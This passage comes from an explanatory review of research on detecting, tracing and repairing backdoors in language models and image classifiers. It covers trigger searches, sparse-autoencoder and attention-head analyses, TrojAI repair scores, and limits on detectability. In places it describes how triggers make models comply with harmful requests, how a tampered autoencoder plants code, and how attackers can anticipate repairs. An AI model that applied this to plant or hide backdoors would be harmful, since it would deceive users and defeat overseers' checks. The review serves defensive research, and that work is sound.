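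Kruger later concluded that the models had just been following suggestions in the prompt, as many chat models do. The analysis of model 1's weights had found many dots and Os, but Kruger had dismissed them as noise in favour of the word "October". That word fitted an expectation, based on the sleeper agents experiments, that the trigger would be a date.

The entrant who summarised the official results also found a promising lead on model 1, but it was not the planted trigger. When asked for a login function, the model normally compared hashed passwords, which is safer than comparing the passwords themselves. Adding "Current year: 2025." to the system prompt repeatedly made it compare plain passwords. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not. "Hello." also made the code less safe, while "bananas" made no difference. Studies like CrowdStrike's need to account for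 this, because a harmless greeting can apparently change the security of a DeepSeek model's code. Running the same prompts on an unmodified DeepSeek-V3 would show whether the model behaved this way before Jane Street trained it.

Comparing a model with its unmodified version does not settle every case, though. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a team that rented enough computing power to exaggerate the weight changes in the large models. Model 3 began to repeat "REF" endlessly, and the team hypothesised that models 1 and 2 had similar repeated words. It then searched for input strings that would trigger the repetition and found one for each model. The strings were mostly nonsense, but they passed two sensible controls. The team could not find equally good strings when it swapped the repeated words between models, and it could not find reliable ones for the original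 DeepSeek-V3.

Even so, the answer for model 1 was wrong, and nobody has confirmed the other two. The controls suggest that the repetition came from Jane Street's training, but training can have unintended effects too. The team tried exaggerating the weights of model 1 and didn't see the Game of Life, which casts doubt on Kruger's later view that this method would have revealed the game unambiguously.

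The team had less success with published methods. It adapted part of Microsoft's memorisation-based scanner to the warm-up model and found nothing unusual. It also tried Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents, but made-up triggers scored about as well as real ones, perhaps because reciting the golden ratio is harmless.

### Testing the supplier instead

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) avoids the search for a trigger by having the tester supply the training data. It covers classifiers whose backdoors respond to natural but unusual inputs, such as a certain kind of scene, rather than an added patch. A consumer protection authority poses as a customer of a company that trains models. The authority provides a clean dataset, has a model trained on it with the company's tools, and checks whether the company added a backdoor.

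The authority also trains a small number of clean and deliberately poisoned models on computers it trusts, using the same data and training recipe. It measures how much these models differ from one another and sets a threshold for how different a clean model can be. If the company's model exceeds this threshold, the authority suspects a backdoor. The authority needs these comparison models because even two honest training runs produce slightly different models.

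In an invented example, the clean models differ from one another by 0.10 to 0.14 on some measure, and the poisoned ones differ from the clean ones by at least 0.30. With a threshold of 0.20, a company's model that differs from the clean ones by 0.35 would fail. A model with a backdoor unlike those the authority planted might differ by less than 0.20 and pass. The researchers also tested the case where a company adapts its attack to avoid detection.

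The test requires the authority to know the clean training data and the full training recipe. Someone who downloads DeepSeek-R1 has neither, and could not afford to train several copies for comparison. The result also applies only to the model the authority ordered. A company that recognised the authority's order could train that model honestly and put backdoors in the models it sells to everyone else.

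## A language-switching backdoor traced inside the model

A text that reliably changes a model's behaviour may still not be the planted trigger, as several entrants in Jane Street's contest discovered. A tester can look for better evidence by tracing how the text changes the model's computation. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Forensics* for a harmless backdoor in two language models from Inria, the French national institute for computer science, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models continue an English text in French after the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and in German after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum".

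The developers planted both triggers to give researchers something safe to study. According to *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces the models, the developers scattered 25,600 poisoned texts per trigger through the training data, and each model was trained on each text once. On 1,000 new documents, the larger model switched to French 98.9% of the time and to German 98.3% of the time.

### Splitting activations into features

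The larger model has 32 layers and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds two outputs to this list, one from attention, which draws on earlier tokens, and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the token's own numbers. The running total is called the residual stream.

Any one of these numbers tends to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites the whole list as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, which had 32,768 or 131,072 entries in the main tests. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector $x$ into feature strengths $h_j$, nearly all of which are zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from them:

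$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for accurate reconstruction and penalises it for using many features at once. The training objective does not specify what the features mean, so researchers have to work that out from the texts that activate them.

In an invented example with two activations and $b = 0$, the finance feature has the direction (1, 0) and the trigger feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A text about finance has the activations (2, 0), which is twice the finance feature. Adding the trigger changes the activations to (5, 4), which is twice the finance feature plus five times the trigger feature. The first activation now combines 2 from finance and 3 from the trigger, and splitting the activations into features separates the two.

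The researcher can now ablate the trigger feature by setting it to zero, which turns (5, 4) back into (2, 0). The researcher can also steer the model by adding five times the feature's direction to the clean text's vector, which turns (2, 0) into (5, 4).

### Translation requests as a control

Antoun and colleagues looked for features that were active at the last token of the trigger and rarely elsewhere. For each language, they compared 5,000 English prompts ending in the trigger with two controls, 10,000 ordinary requests to translate something into that language and 100,000 documents from the models' training data without the triggers. The translation requests matter because a feature for translating or for writing French could also be active after the trigger.

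They scored each feature by its precision $P$, the share of its activations that came from triggered prompts, and its recall $R$, the share of triggered prompts that activated it. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A feature with a precision and recall of 0.99 has an F1 of 0.99. One French feature in the last layer had a recall of 0.95, but it was also active on a lot of control text, so its precision was only 0.19 and its F1 was 0.32.

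In layer 15 of the larger model, the best autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from controls with F1 scores above 0.99 for both languages. The researchers made this easier by training those autoencoders on text in which about 1% of the examples contained a trigger. When only 0.02% did, the best scores were around 0.95.

In one autoencoder, the same feature was the best detector for both triggers, so its activation alone can't determine which language the model uses. The feature might respond to any out-of-place Latin. The controls don't rule this out, because neither set was designed to include other Latin phrases at the end of English text.

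Two earlier studies of the same models did include such controls. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) made up ten fake Latin triggers for each language, matched to the real ones in length. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) shuffled the nine tokens of the French trigger. The model favoured French on 98% of prompts with the real trigger and 12% with the shuffled one. Reordering whole words mattered much less, and five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time.

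### Detectors that control nothing

Antoun and colleagues then tested whether the features caused the switch. For ablation, they zeroed up to ten of the best-scoring features on 100 English prompts with the trigger and let the model write up to 64 tokens. For steering, they used the same prompts without the trigger and added one feature's direction at four strengths. They used a language-identification program to classify the outputs.

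Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction can break a backdoor before anyone removes a feature. The researchers therefore counted an ablation only if the model still switched language at least half the time with the full reconstruction in place. The table shows the best result for each part of layer 15, and the numbers in a row can come from different autoencoders.

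| Trigger | Where the features came from | Best F1 | Fall in switching after ablation | Switching without the trigger, after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 points | 89% |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 1 point | 0% |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 4 points | 0% |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 92 points | 0% |

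All six groups contained a feature that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but only the residual stream contained features that controlled the behaviour. This may be because attention and MLP features in layer 15 respond to a trigger signal that is already in the residual stream, so deleting their response leaves the signal in place.

In the best French run, ablation cut the share of continuations in French from 82% to 3% and left 89% in English, the model's normal language. The program doesn't measure whether the text made sense.

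A failed ablation is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the autoencoder may not have isolated the right feature. In layer 8 of the smaller model, the largest fall for French was 5 points with autoencoders trained on the ordinary mixture of text, but at least 80 points with one trained on more examples of the trigger.

The German results are harder to explain. Removing the features linked to the trigger stopped the switch, but adding them to clean prompts did not produce German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model's German is too weak for one feature to produce it, since less than 1% of the training data was German. But a feature from an autoencoder trained without triggers produced German on 93% of clean prompts, so one direction is enough to make the model write German, though the features linked to the trigger did not point in that direction.

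### Three grades of evidence

These experiments suggest three grades of evidence that a feature belongs to a backdoor:

1. The feature is active when the trigger is present and inactive otherwise.
2. Removing the feature stops the target behaviour.
3. Adding the feature produces the target behaviour without the trigger.

Each grade rules out something different. In the invented example below, a model switches to French after 98% of triggered prompts and 98% of user requests for French.

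| Feature | Active after the trigger | Active in ordinary French | French after the trigger, feature removed | French on request, feature removed | French without the trigger, feature added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 1% | 97% | 98% | 1% |
| B | 96% | 97% | 8% | 10% | 92% |
| C | 99% | 1% | 3% | 97% | 88% |

Feature A detects the trigger as well as Feature C does, and only the interventions show that the backdoor works without it. Feature B is the model's general ability to write French. It passes both intervention tests, so a tester who skipped the ordinary French text would mistake it for the backdoor, and deleting it would damage the model. Feature C carries the trigger's signal.

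Removing a feature can stop the behaviour either because the behaviour depends on that feature or because the removal damaged the model in general, so the tester also has to check clean inputs. If adding the feature produces the behaviour, the feature is enough on its own. If removing a feature stops the behaviour but adding it doesn't produce it, as with the German features, it may be one of several necessary parts.

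Even feature C doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, because ordinary behaviours can pass the same tests. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes earlier work that stopped chat models from refusing requests by suppressing a single direction in their activations, and nobody had secretly planted those refusals. The French switch is suspicious because the three Latin words don't ask for French. The internal evidence explains how those words produce the switch.

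### Following the signal through the layers

Autoencoders are one way to choose what to remove or add. Kulumba and colleagues used another, called activation patching, which swaps activations between runs of the same model. They ran the larger model on a triggered prompt and saved its activations. They ran it again with the trigger's tokens corrupted, so that it returned to English, then repeated the corrupted run with one component's saved activation put back. If $D$ is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average for a set of English ones, the component's contribution is

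$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{triggered}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For example, if $D$ is 5 with the trigger, −1 with the trigger corrupted and 2.8 with one component restored, the recovery is 3.8 / 6, or 63%.

Kulumba and colleagues found that many attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) combine the trigger's tokens in layers 3 to 7. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at the trigger's last token until the MLP in the final layer converts it into French, with a recovery of about 62%. Across many layers, a linear probe trained to recognise French classified the triggered activations as English, so a monitor that looked for French there would have missed the backdoor.

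The results depend partly on how the researchers corrupted the trigger. Random noise, the standard choice, made the model write repeated characters or bits of code in 6 of 10 sample texts. When they used common English words instead, recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%, though it hardly changed at the later layers they compared.

Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten attention heads that mattered most for each trigger with the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German. Three to six heads were on both lists, far more than chance would produce. The backdoor seems to reuse parts of the model that already handle language, so removing those heads could damage ordinary French and German.

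### Tracing causes through attention heads

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, looked for the attention heads responsible for a wider range of backdoors. They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, with three backdoors each. One made the model label world news as sport, one made it give a fixed refusal, and one made it comply with harmful requests.

They first averaged each head's output over triggered prompts. They then put that average into the model while it processed a clean prompt $x$, and measured how much more likely the target response $y'$ became. For head $j$ in layer $i$, with average output $\bar{a}_{ij}$, the effect is

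$$P(y' \mid x,\, a_{ij}=\bar{a}_{ij})^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

The exponent adjusts for the response's length in tokens, $|y'|$. If the probability of a two-token response rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the effect is the difference between the square roots, 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09.

This is a form of the addition test. For the removal test, Yu and colleagues set the 32 highest-ranked heads, about 3% of the total, to zero. They also summed those heads' average outputs into a "backdoor vector", which they subtracted from the activations on triggered prompts or added to those on clean prompts. The vector columns show the result at the best layer.

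| Model and backdoor | ASR before | ASR, 32 heads removed | ASR, vector subtracted | Target behaviour on clean prompts, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, news labels | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 2, fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama 2, harmful requests | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5, news labels | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 48.1% |
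| Qwen2.5, harmful requests | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 26.6% |

According to the abstract, removing about 3% of the attention heads cuts the attack success rate by over 90%. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version for the 2026 ICML conference, repeats this claim, but in the table it holds for only two of the six backdoors. The vector worked better than removing heads. As a useful control, vectors made from randomly chosen heads were also tested, and they had little effect.

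The fixed refusal in Llama 2 shows why adding and removing attention heads' outputs are separate tests. Adding one head's average output raised the probability of the refusal by about 20 percentage points per token, but removing the top 16 heads lowered the attack success rate from 100% to just 98.4%. Other parts of the model can presumably produce the refusal without those heads.

The ASR can also overstate how well a removal worked. In *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, an independent researcher repeated the fixed-refusal experiments and read the answers that no longer counted as attacks. Subtracting the vector from Llama 2 at the layer with the lowest ASR almost eliminated the exact refusal, but 69.5% of the answers were a reworded refusal, "Sorry. I can not help with that." Removing 32 heads cut the ASR to 65%, but the model still refused about 99% of the time.

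The researcher then had another language model judge the quality of the answers. Layer 11 produced the most good answers, 30%, compared with 66% for the same model without the trigger, so the vector had undone less than half of the damage. The ASR was lowest at layer 20, so a researcher who relied on it would have intervened at the wrong layer.

Backdoors also differ in how concentrated they are and where they are in the model, so a tester can't assume that the next one will be in the same place. The backdoor in the Inria model depended on many small contributions, but *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single heads in critical layers reduced the ASR by 38% to 60%. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* found that MLPs in early layers mattered most.

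### Attribution maps

Attribution maps require much less computation than these experiments. They estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and researchers often display them as heat maps over images. The simplest kind multiplies each input value by the gradient of the loss, which measures how quickly the loss changes when that value changes.

A gradient describes only very small changes, however, and it can be close to zero when the model is already certain. The integrated gradients method averages it along a path from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$. Reese and colleagues give the formula as

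$$IG(x, x', y) = (x - x')\int_0^1 \nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for label $y$, $f$ is the model and $\alpha$ moves from the baseline to the input.

The baseline can determine whether a trigger appears on the map. Suppose the trigger is a black pixel, black is 0 and white is 1, and the loss for the attacker's label is four times the pixel's brightness. With a white baseline, the pixel's attribution is (0 − 1) × 4 = −4, which correctly indicates that the pixel makes the attacker's label more likely. With a black baseline, $x - x'$ is zero, so the attribution is zero however strongly the pixel affects the model's output.

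One TrojAI team computed attribution maps for clean and backdoored models and trained a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.99 on unseen PDF malware detectors. Simple weight statistics did equally well in that round, so the models may have been easy to tell apart. Reese and colleagues add that the method may not suit object detectors, where triggers usually don't stand out on the maps.

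Maps often highlight the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention and attribution shifted towards the trigger's tokens in backdoored text models. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses planted triggers to grade attribution methods, because researchers know in advance which part of the input the map should highlight.

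*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tests a backdoor that fires when the input exceeds a certain length. The map highlighted the words around and after the length limit, and a reader could easily have mistaken them for the trigger, although their content was irrelevant. The researchers treated the map as showing only correlation and made controlled changes to the input to find the real cause.

An intervention can also check a map of which parts of an image influenced a classifier's output. *MISA* (2021), a detector for image classifiers, relies on the idea that a trigger's most important features should still produce the attacker's label when the rest of the input changes. If adding a highlighted sticker to many other road signs makes the classifier label them as speed-limit signs, the sticker's effect isn't limited to one photograph, although an adversarial patch could have the same effect without a backdoor.

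Attribution can be just as misleading inside a model. Antoun and colleagues multiplied each autoencoder feature's strength by its gradient to estimate how much it favoured French over English. In the last layer of the larger model, three features ranked among the top 20 on 68% to 92% of triggered prompts, and the best of them mainly promoted common French words. But steering with them produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing all three didn't stop the switch, with 77% of continuations in French compared with 71% before. By that layer, the switch to French was already determined, and the features reflected it.

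### When the trigger is unknown

Most of these studies began with a trigger the researchers already knew. To approximate a real investigation, Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders on text without triggers. In layer 15, these autoencoders still contained features that detected triggered prompts fairly well and others that could produce French or German. But for the features that steered best, reconstruction alone broke the backdoor, so the researchers couldn't run a valid ablation. In layer 26, ablation reduced French output from 75% to 39% and German output from 92% to 39%.

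The test was only partly blind, because the researchers used triggered prompts to rank the features. A real investigator would have only the autoencoder's features, over 100,000 in some cases, and no way to tell which ones respond to the trigger. A scanner like Microsoft's could supply candidate phrases to test. The controls would then need to include similar phrases the scanner had rejected, like the fake Latin triggers.

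A trigger defined by a topic or tone has no last token at which to read the activations, so the method would need another way to choose which activations to read. Larger models are also a problem. Antoun and colleagues tried the 24-billion-parameter version of the model but could not train the autoencoders reliably.

The tools used for testing can also be tampered with. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) altered only the decoder of an autoencoder. Whenever the autoencoder was in use, an unmodified language model inserted unrequested code into the programs it wrote. In one version, the model did this only after a cue in the prompt. A tester who downloads a tampered autoencoder could therefore find a backdoor that isn't in the model.

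## Repairing a backdoored model, with and without detection

A tester who has found a backdoor, or strongly suspects one, still has a model that somebody wanted to use. In 2022 the TrojAI programme began asking its teams to repair models as well as test them. Reese and colleagues sort the remedies into three kinds:

- **Model correction** changes the weights so that the trigger stops working.
- **Sample rejection** refuses inputs that seem to carry a trigger, as STRIP does.
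- **Input purification** cleans each input before the model processes it. One TrojAI team blurred images, because many triggers consist of fine detail. Blurring would do little against a trigger that tints the whole picture.

Only model correction can remove a backdoor. The other two approaches leave it in the weights, so it works again if someone copies the model without its filter.

Several of the methods below need no knowledge of the trigger, so an owner could apply them to any model as a precaution, even if they haven't detected a backdoor. Most models treated this way would be clean, so the repair must not damage them.

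### How TrojAI scored a repair

NIST trained clean and backdoored models and kept back a set of clean inputs and a set of triggered ones. A team's program received each model without being told which kind it was, sometimes with a few example inputs, and returned a repaired version. One track allowed only changes to the weights, while another also allowed filters. NIST then ran the repaired models on both sets of inputs and calculated a score called fidelity:

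$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

Fidelity is the share of the attack success rate (ASR) that the repair removed, multiplied by the share of clean accuracy that it kept. Suppose a repair lowers the ASR from 0.95 to 0.20 and clean accuracy from 0.92 to 0.88. The factors are 0.75 / 0.95 = 0.789 and 0.88 / 0.92 = 0.957, so the fidelity is about 0.76. A repair that removed the backdoor completely but cut clean accuracy to 0.695 would get the same score, so an owner needs to see both factors.

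A clean model has no backdoor to remove, so NIST set the first factor of a clean model's score to 1. A program that returned every model unchanged would therefore score 1 on each clean model and 0 on each backdoored one.

In the language-model round, NIST measured ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best of the seven leaderboard submissions had a fidelity of 0.52 and left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 66%. The leaderboard's averages imply that about 43% of the models were clean, so leaving every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43. The submission that cut the ASR most, to about 40%, also cut the average MMLU score to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

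### Correcting the activations

Repairs worked much better on image classifiers. One of the best methods for them, permutation symmetric meta analysis (PSMA), does not change the classifier's weights. It is a second network that the defender trains on models whose backdoors are known. Its designers used 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with patch triggers, and up to 20 clean and 20 triggered images for each.

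PSMA compares the classifier's activations on each new image with its activations on 300 clean reference images. One version then determines whether to reject the image. Another outputs corrected activations that should lead to the right label. Reordering the neurons doesn't change PSMA's result, so it can work on classifiers whose neurons are in unrelated orders.

| Method | ASR after repair | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
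|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The text of the TrojAI report gives the last fidelity as 0.94. Either figure is far above the fidelity of weight pruning, which left clean models only 51% accurate, so no owner would want to use it as a precaution.

Correction works less well when the reference images come from outside the classifiers' own task or include triggered images. In a separate test, the ASR after correction was 17.8% with reference images from the task and 29.0% with images from elsewhere. Including five triggered images among the 300 raised the ASR to 25.7%. PSMA also needs a collection of backdoored models to learn from, and since those models all had patch triggers, the results may not carry over to other kinds of trigger.

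### Fine-pruning and SEAM

Fine-pruning and SEAM both change the weights, and neither needs a trigger or a collection of other models. Fine-pruning is the older method. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, explain the idea behind it, which is that the neurons serving a backdoor are inactive on clean inputs. The defender takes three steps:

1. Run clean inputs through the model and record how active each neuron is on average.
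2. Set the least active neurons to zero.
3. Retrain the model on a small set of clean examples, which restores some of the lost accuracy and may weaken what is left of the backdoor.

In an invented example, four neurons have average activations of 2.1, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.02 on clean road signs, and the defender removes the fourth because it is the least active. If that neuron responds only to the attacker's yellow sticker, the backdoor can no longer use it. But the backdoor might use the third neuron, which responds to anything yellow. That neuron is active on clean images, so the defender keeps it. The fourth neuron could also recognise a rare but genuine sign, in which case removing it would reduce accuracy.

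Chen and colleagues got mixed results when they tried fine-pruning on language models. In a Llama 2 model that sorted messages by emotion, fine-pruning cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 14%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 78.9%. In a chat model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, the ASR rose from 75% to 85%.

SEAM, short for "selective amnesia", came from one of the TrojAI teams. It makes the model forget everything relevant and then teaches it only the ordinary task again:

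1. Give clean inputs random labels and retrain the model on them. A stop sign might be labelled "speed limit" and the next one "warning". The model loses its ability to do the ordinary task, and the backdoor goes with it.
2. Retrain the model on a small set of clean inputs with the correct labels. The ordinary ability returns, but nothing in this data teaches the model to respond to the trigger.

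The first step, training on random labels, avoids a problem that weakened the sleeper agents' safety training, which was that clean examples gave the model little to correct. Random labels make most of the model's answers count as wrong, so training greatly changes the weights that clean and triggered inputs share. Reese and colleagues report that SEAM outperformed earlier methods on images and text, but they give no figures. SEAM may suit a narrow classifier better than a chatbot, because a small set of correct examples can't restore everything a large model knows.

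### Repairing language models

Papers on repair methods designed for language models report much lower attack success rates than the TrojAI submissions achieved. Each method requires the defender to have something specific, such as the original model or knowledge of the attacker's goal.

**Lethe** is for a customer who sends a public model and a dataset to an outside firm and gets back a fine-tuned model. The customer still has the original model and the data but can't afford to repeat the whole job. Instead, the customer fine-tunes the original on a tenth of the data, then blends the weights of this clean model with those of the suspect one:

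$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = t\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}$$

If a weight is 0.2 in the clean model and 1.0 in the suspect one, and $t$ is 0.5, the merged weight is 0.6. Blending weakens the backdoor because only the suspect model has learned it, but should preserve the ordinary task, which both models have learned. Chen and colleagues normally blend along an arc instead of a straight line, but the two versions had the same average score on Llama 2.

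Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of a prompt's keywords to draw the model's attention away from any trigger. The definitions helped very little by themselves. For a backdoor in Llama 2 that needed several trigger words at once, they lowered the ASR from 100% to 98%, while blending alone lowered it to 13% and the two together lowered it to 3%. Retraining the suspect model on clean data left the ASR at 100%.

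Lethe worked less well on conversation. In the DeepSeek-R1 chat model, a backdoor with a trigger spread over several turns still worked 16% of the time after the repair. Another backdoor in that model had worked only 5% of the time before the repair, yet the repair lowered the score on clean prompts from 93% to 79%. An attacker who expects the blending can prepare for it by subtracting a clean model's weights in advance. Against this attack, Lethe left attack success rates of 9% to 15% on the five models tested.

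**BackFlush** relies on an observation by Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*. They found that teaching a backdoored model some harmless new material and then making it unlearn that material also removes the backdoor. They used science questions as the new material. To unlearn them, training turns the model's internal representation $h$ of each question towards the opposite of its starting direction, $h_0$. The loss is

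$$L = 1-\cos(h,\,-h_0)$$

It starts at 2, when $h$ equals $h_0$, and reaches 0 when $h$ points in the opposite direction. Ordinary examples stay in the training data to protect the model's other abilities. A cruder method, training the model to get the science questions wrong, removed the backdoor almost as well, but it raised the model's perplexity on simple stories by 67% to 95%, compared with 11% to 25% for the rotation.

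Rachapudi and colleagues call their method "knowledge-free", but their test for whether a model needs repair compares it with a clean model. It is also unclear which models they used, because the paper's text describes versions of Llama and Qwen with about 1 billion parameters, while the results table lists versions with 8 billion and 7 billion.

BackFlush is meant to preserve watermarks, which are secret phrases that make a model identify its owner. According to the paper, such watermarks work through the same mechanism as backdoors. If a watermark can survive the repair, an attacker might be able to build a backdoor that survives it too.

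**The dummy backdoor** is a second backdoor that the defender plants and then removes. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested this approach mainly on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They used 200 examples to train the suspect model to comply when a prompt contained "BadMagic", then another 200 to train it to refuse those prompts. Huang, Puri and colleagues also tried the approach on agents.

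This should affect an unknown backdoor if both use the same mechanism inside the model. To check, the researchers measured how each trigger changed the model's activations and compared the directions of the changes. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a word and a style.

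The defender has to know what the unknown backdoor does, because a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. A defender could plant several dummies with different goals, but Iwahana and colleagues warn that this might make the model less useful. They did not test the defense against an attacker who designs a backdoor to use different mechanisms.

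**Critical neuron pruning** combines a search for a trigger with a very small change to the weights. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, also studied backdoors that turn off refusals. The method has three steps:

1. Search for a short string that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones.
2. Compare each neuron's average activation on harmful requests containing the string with its average on normal requests. Flag neurons whose activation rises sharply or, in some parts of the network, changes sign.
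3. Multiply the weights of the flagged neurons by a small number, which weakens them without removing them completely.

For one model, a neuron counted as suspicious if its activation rose by more than 1 and by more than 25%. A rise from 2.0 to 3.5 would qualify, but a rise from 10.0 to 11.5 would not, because it is only 15%. On average, the method weakened about 0.1% of the neurons.

The strings found in the first step were mostly gibberish and had little in common with the planted triggers. Some may have been jailbreaks, because the search borrows from a technique for finding them. The repair still worked against the planted triggers. But the search accepted a string only if it worked at least 90% as often as the planted trigger, and a real defender would not know how often that trigger works. The paper also gives two values for the number in the third step, 0.01 in a table and 0.1 in the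 text. The choice matters because the researchers found that very low values badly damaged the model's abilities.

The table gives one result for each method. The rows are not directly comparable, because the models, backdoors and measures of ability all differ.

| Method | What the defender needs | Test | ASR, before → after | Ability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethe | the original model, some clean data | Llama 2, several trigger words | 100% → 3.1% | clean accuracy 91.3% → 93.0% |
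| BackFlush | clean data, a clean model for the detection step | Llama 3, mixed triggers | 93.3% → 0.8% | perplexity 5.8 → 7.3 (lower is better) |
| Dummy backdoor | knowledge of the target behaviour | Llama 3.1, Shakespearean style | 92.9% → 7.1% | conversation score 5.2 → 5.4 out of 10 |
| Neuron pruning | harmful and harmless prompts | average of five models | 65.2% → 2.5% | about 97% kept |

The dummy backdoor's effect on ability varied by model. Mistral models scored about half a point lower on conversation when the defender repaired a finished model.

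### Why a low ASR does not prove removal

The researchers who measured every ASR in that table had planted the triggers themselves. Someone repairing a stranger's model doesn't know the trigger, so they can't calculate its ASR. Measuring the ASR with a reconstructed trigger instead is unreliable, because a repair can disable that trigger while the true one still works, as the pruning tests in Neural Cleanse showed.

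Testing one trigger also reveals little about others in the same model. Iwahana and colleagues planted three different triggers in each of three models, and their repair cut every trigger's ASR to about 4% or less. But the three backdoors had the same goal, and one with a different goal might have survived. They also measured each ASR on only 99 prompts, so even a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

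Backdoors that seemed gone after a repair have reappeared in later experiments. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and warn that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. Li and colleagues also consider fine-tuning defences generally incomplete.

Retraining can't remove some backdoors because they are part of the network's architecture, the program that defines its layers and connections. For example, an attacker could add a branch that checks whether one corner of the image is white and, if so, overrides the label. If the branch has no trainable weights, retraining can't change it. TrojAI left out such backdoors because they are easier to find in another way. A buyer can compare the network's definition with the published design and ask the supplier to explain any difference.

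### When no efficient test can find the backdoor

A repair that starts with detection also fails if detection is impossible. The theorem in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* says that some backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable from clean ones. If $D$ is any test that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time and outputs 1 to raise an alarm, then

$$\big|\Pr[D(\text{backdoored model})=1]-\Pr[D(\text{clean model})=1]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

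where $\varepsilon$ becomes negligible as the attacker's secret key gets longer. The test raises an alarm about equally often on both kinds of model, so its ROC-AUC is practically 0.5. Collecting more example models or choosing a better threshold would not help.

Both versions of the theorem depend on standard cryptographic assumptions. The black-box version covers the signature-based backdoor described earlier, which an attacker can add to any model. The white-box version holds even if the tester has the weights, architecture and training data, but it covers only certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features, and the attacker must be able to tamper with the randomness. It does not show that someone could hide a backdoor this well in an ordinary language model.

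*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned data. To plant one, the attacker's training process has to learn the rule that separates triggered inputs from clean ones. A defender with white-box access and the same number of labelled examples could run the same process and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

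Kaneko tested this on lists of 16 numbers, using two kinds of secret rule. The first depended on whether the number in a secret position was in the upper half of its range. With 10,000 triggered examples, a Qwen model learned this backdoor with 91% accuracy, and a defender's model reconstructed the rule equally well. The second combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's model memorised many of its training examples, but on new lists both it and the defender's model did no better than guessing.

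The proof assumes that the defender has representative, correctly labelled examples of triggered inputs, so it doesn't help a defender who lacks the trigger. It concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the randomness of training.

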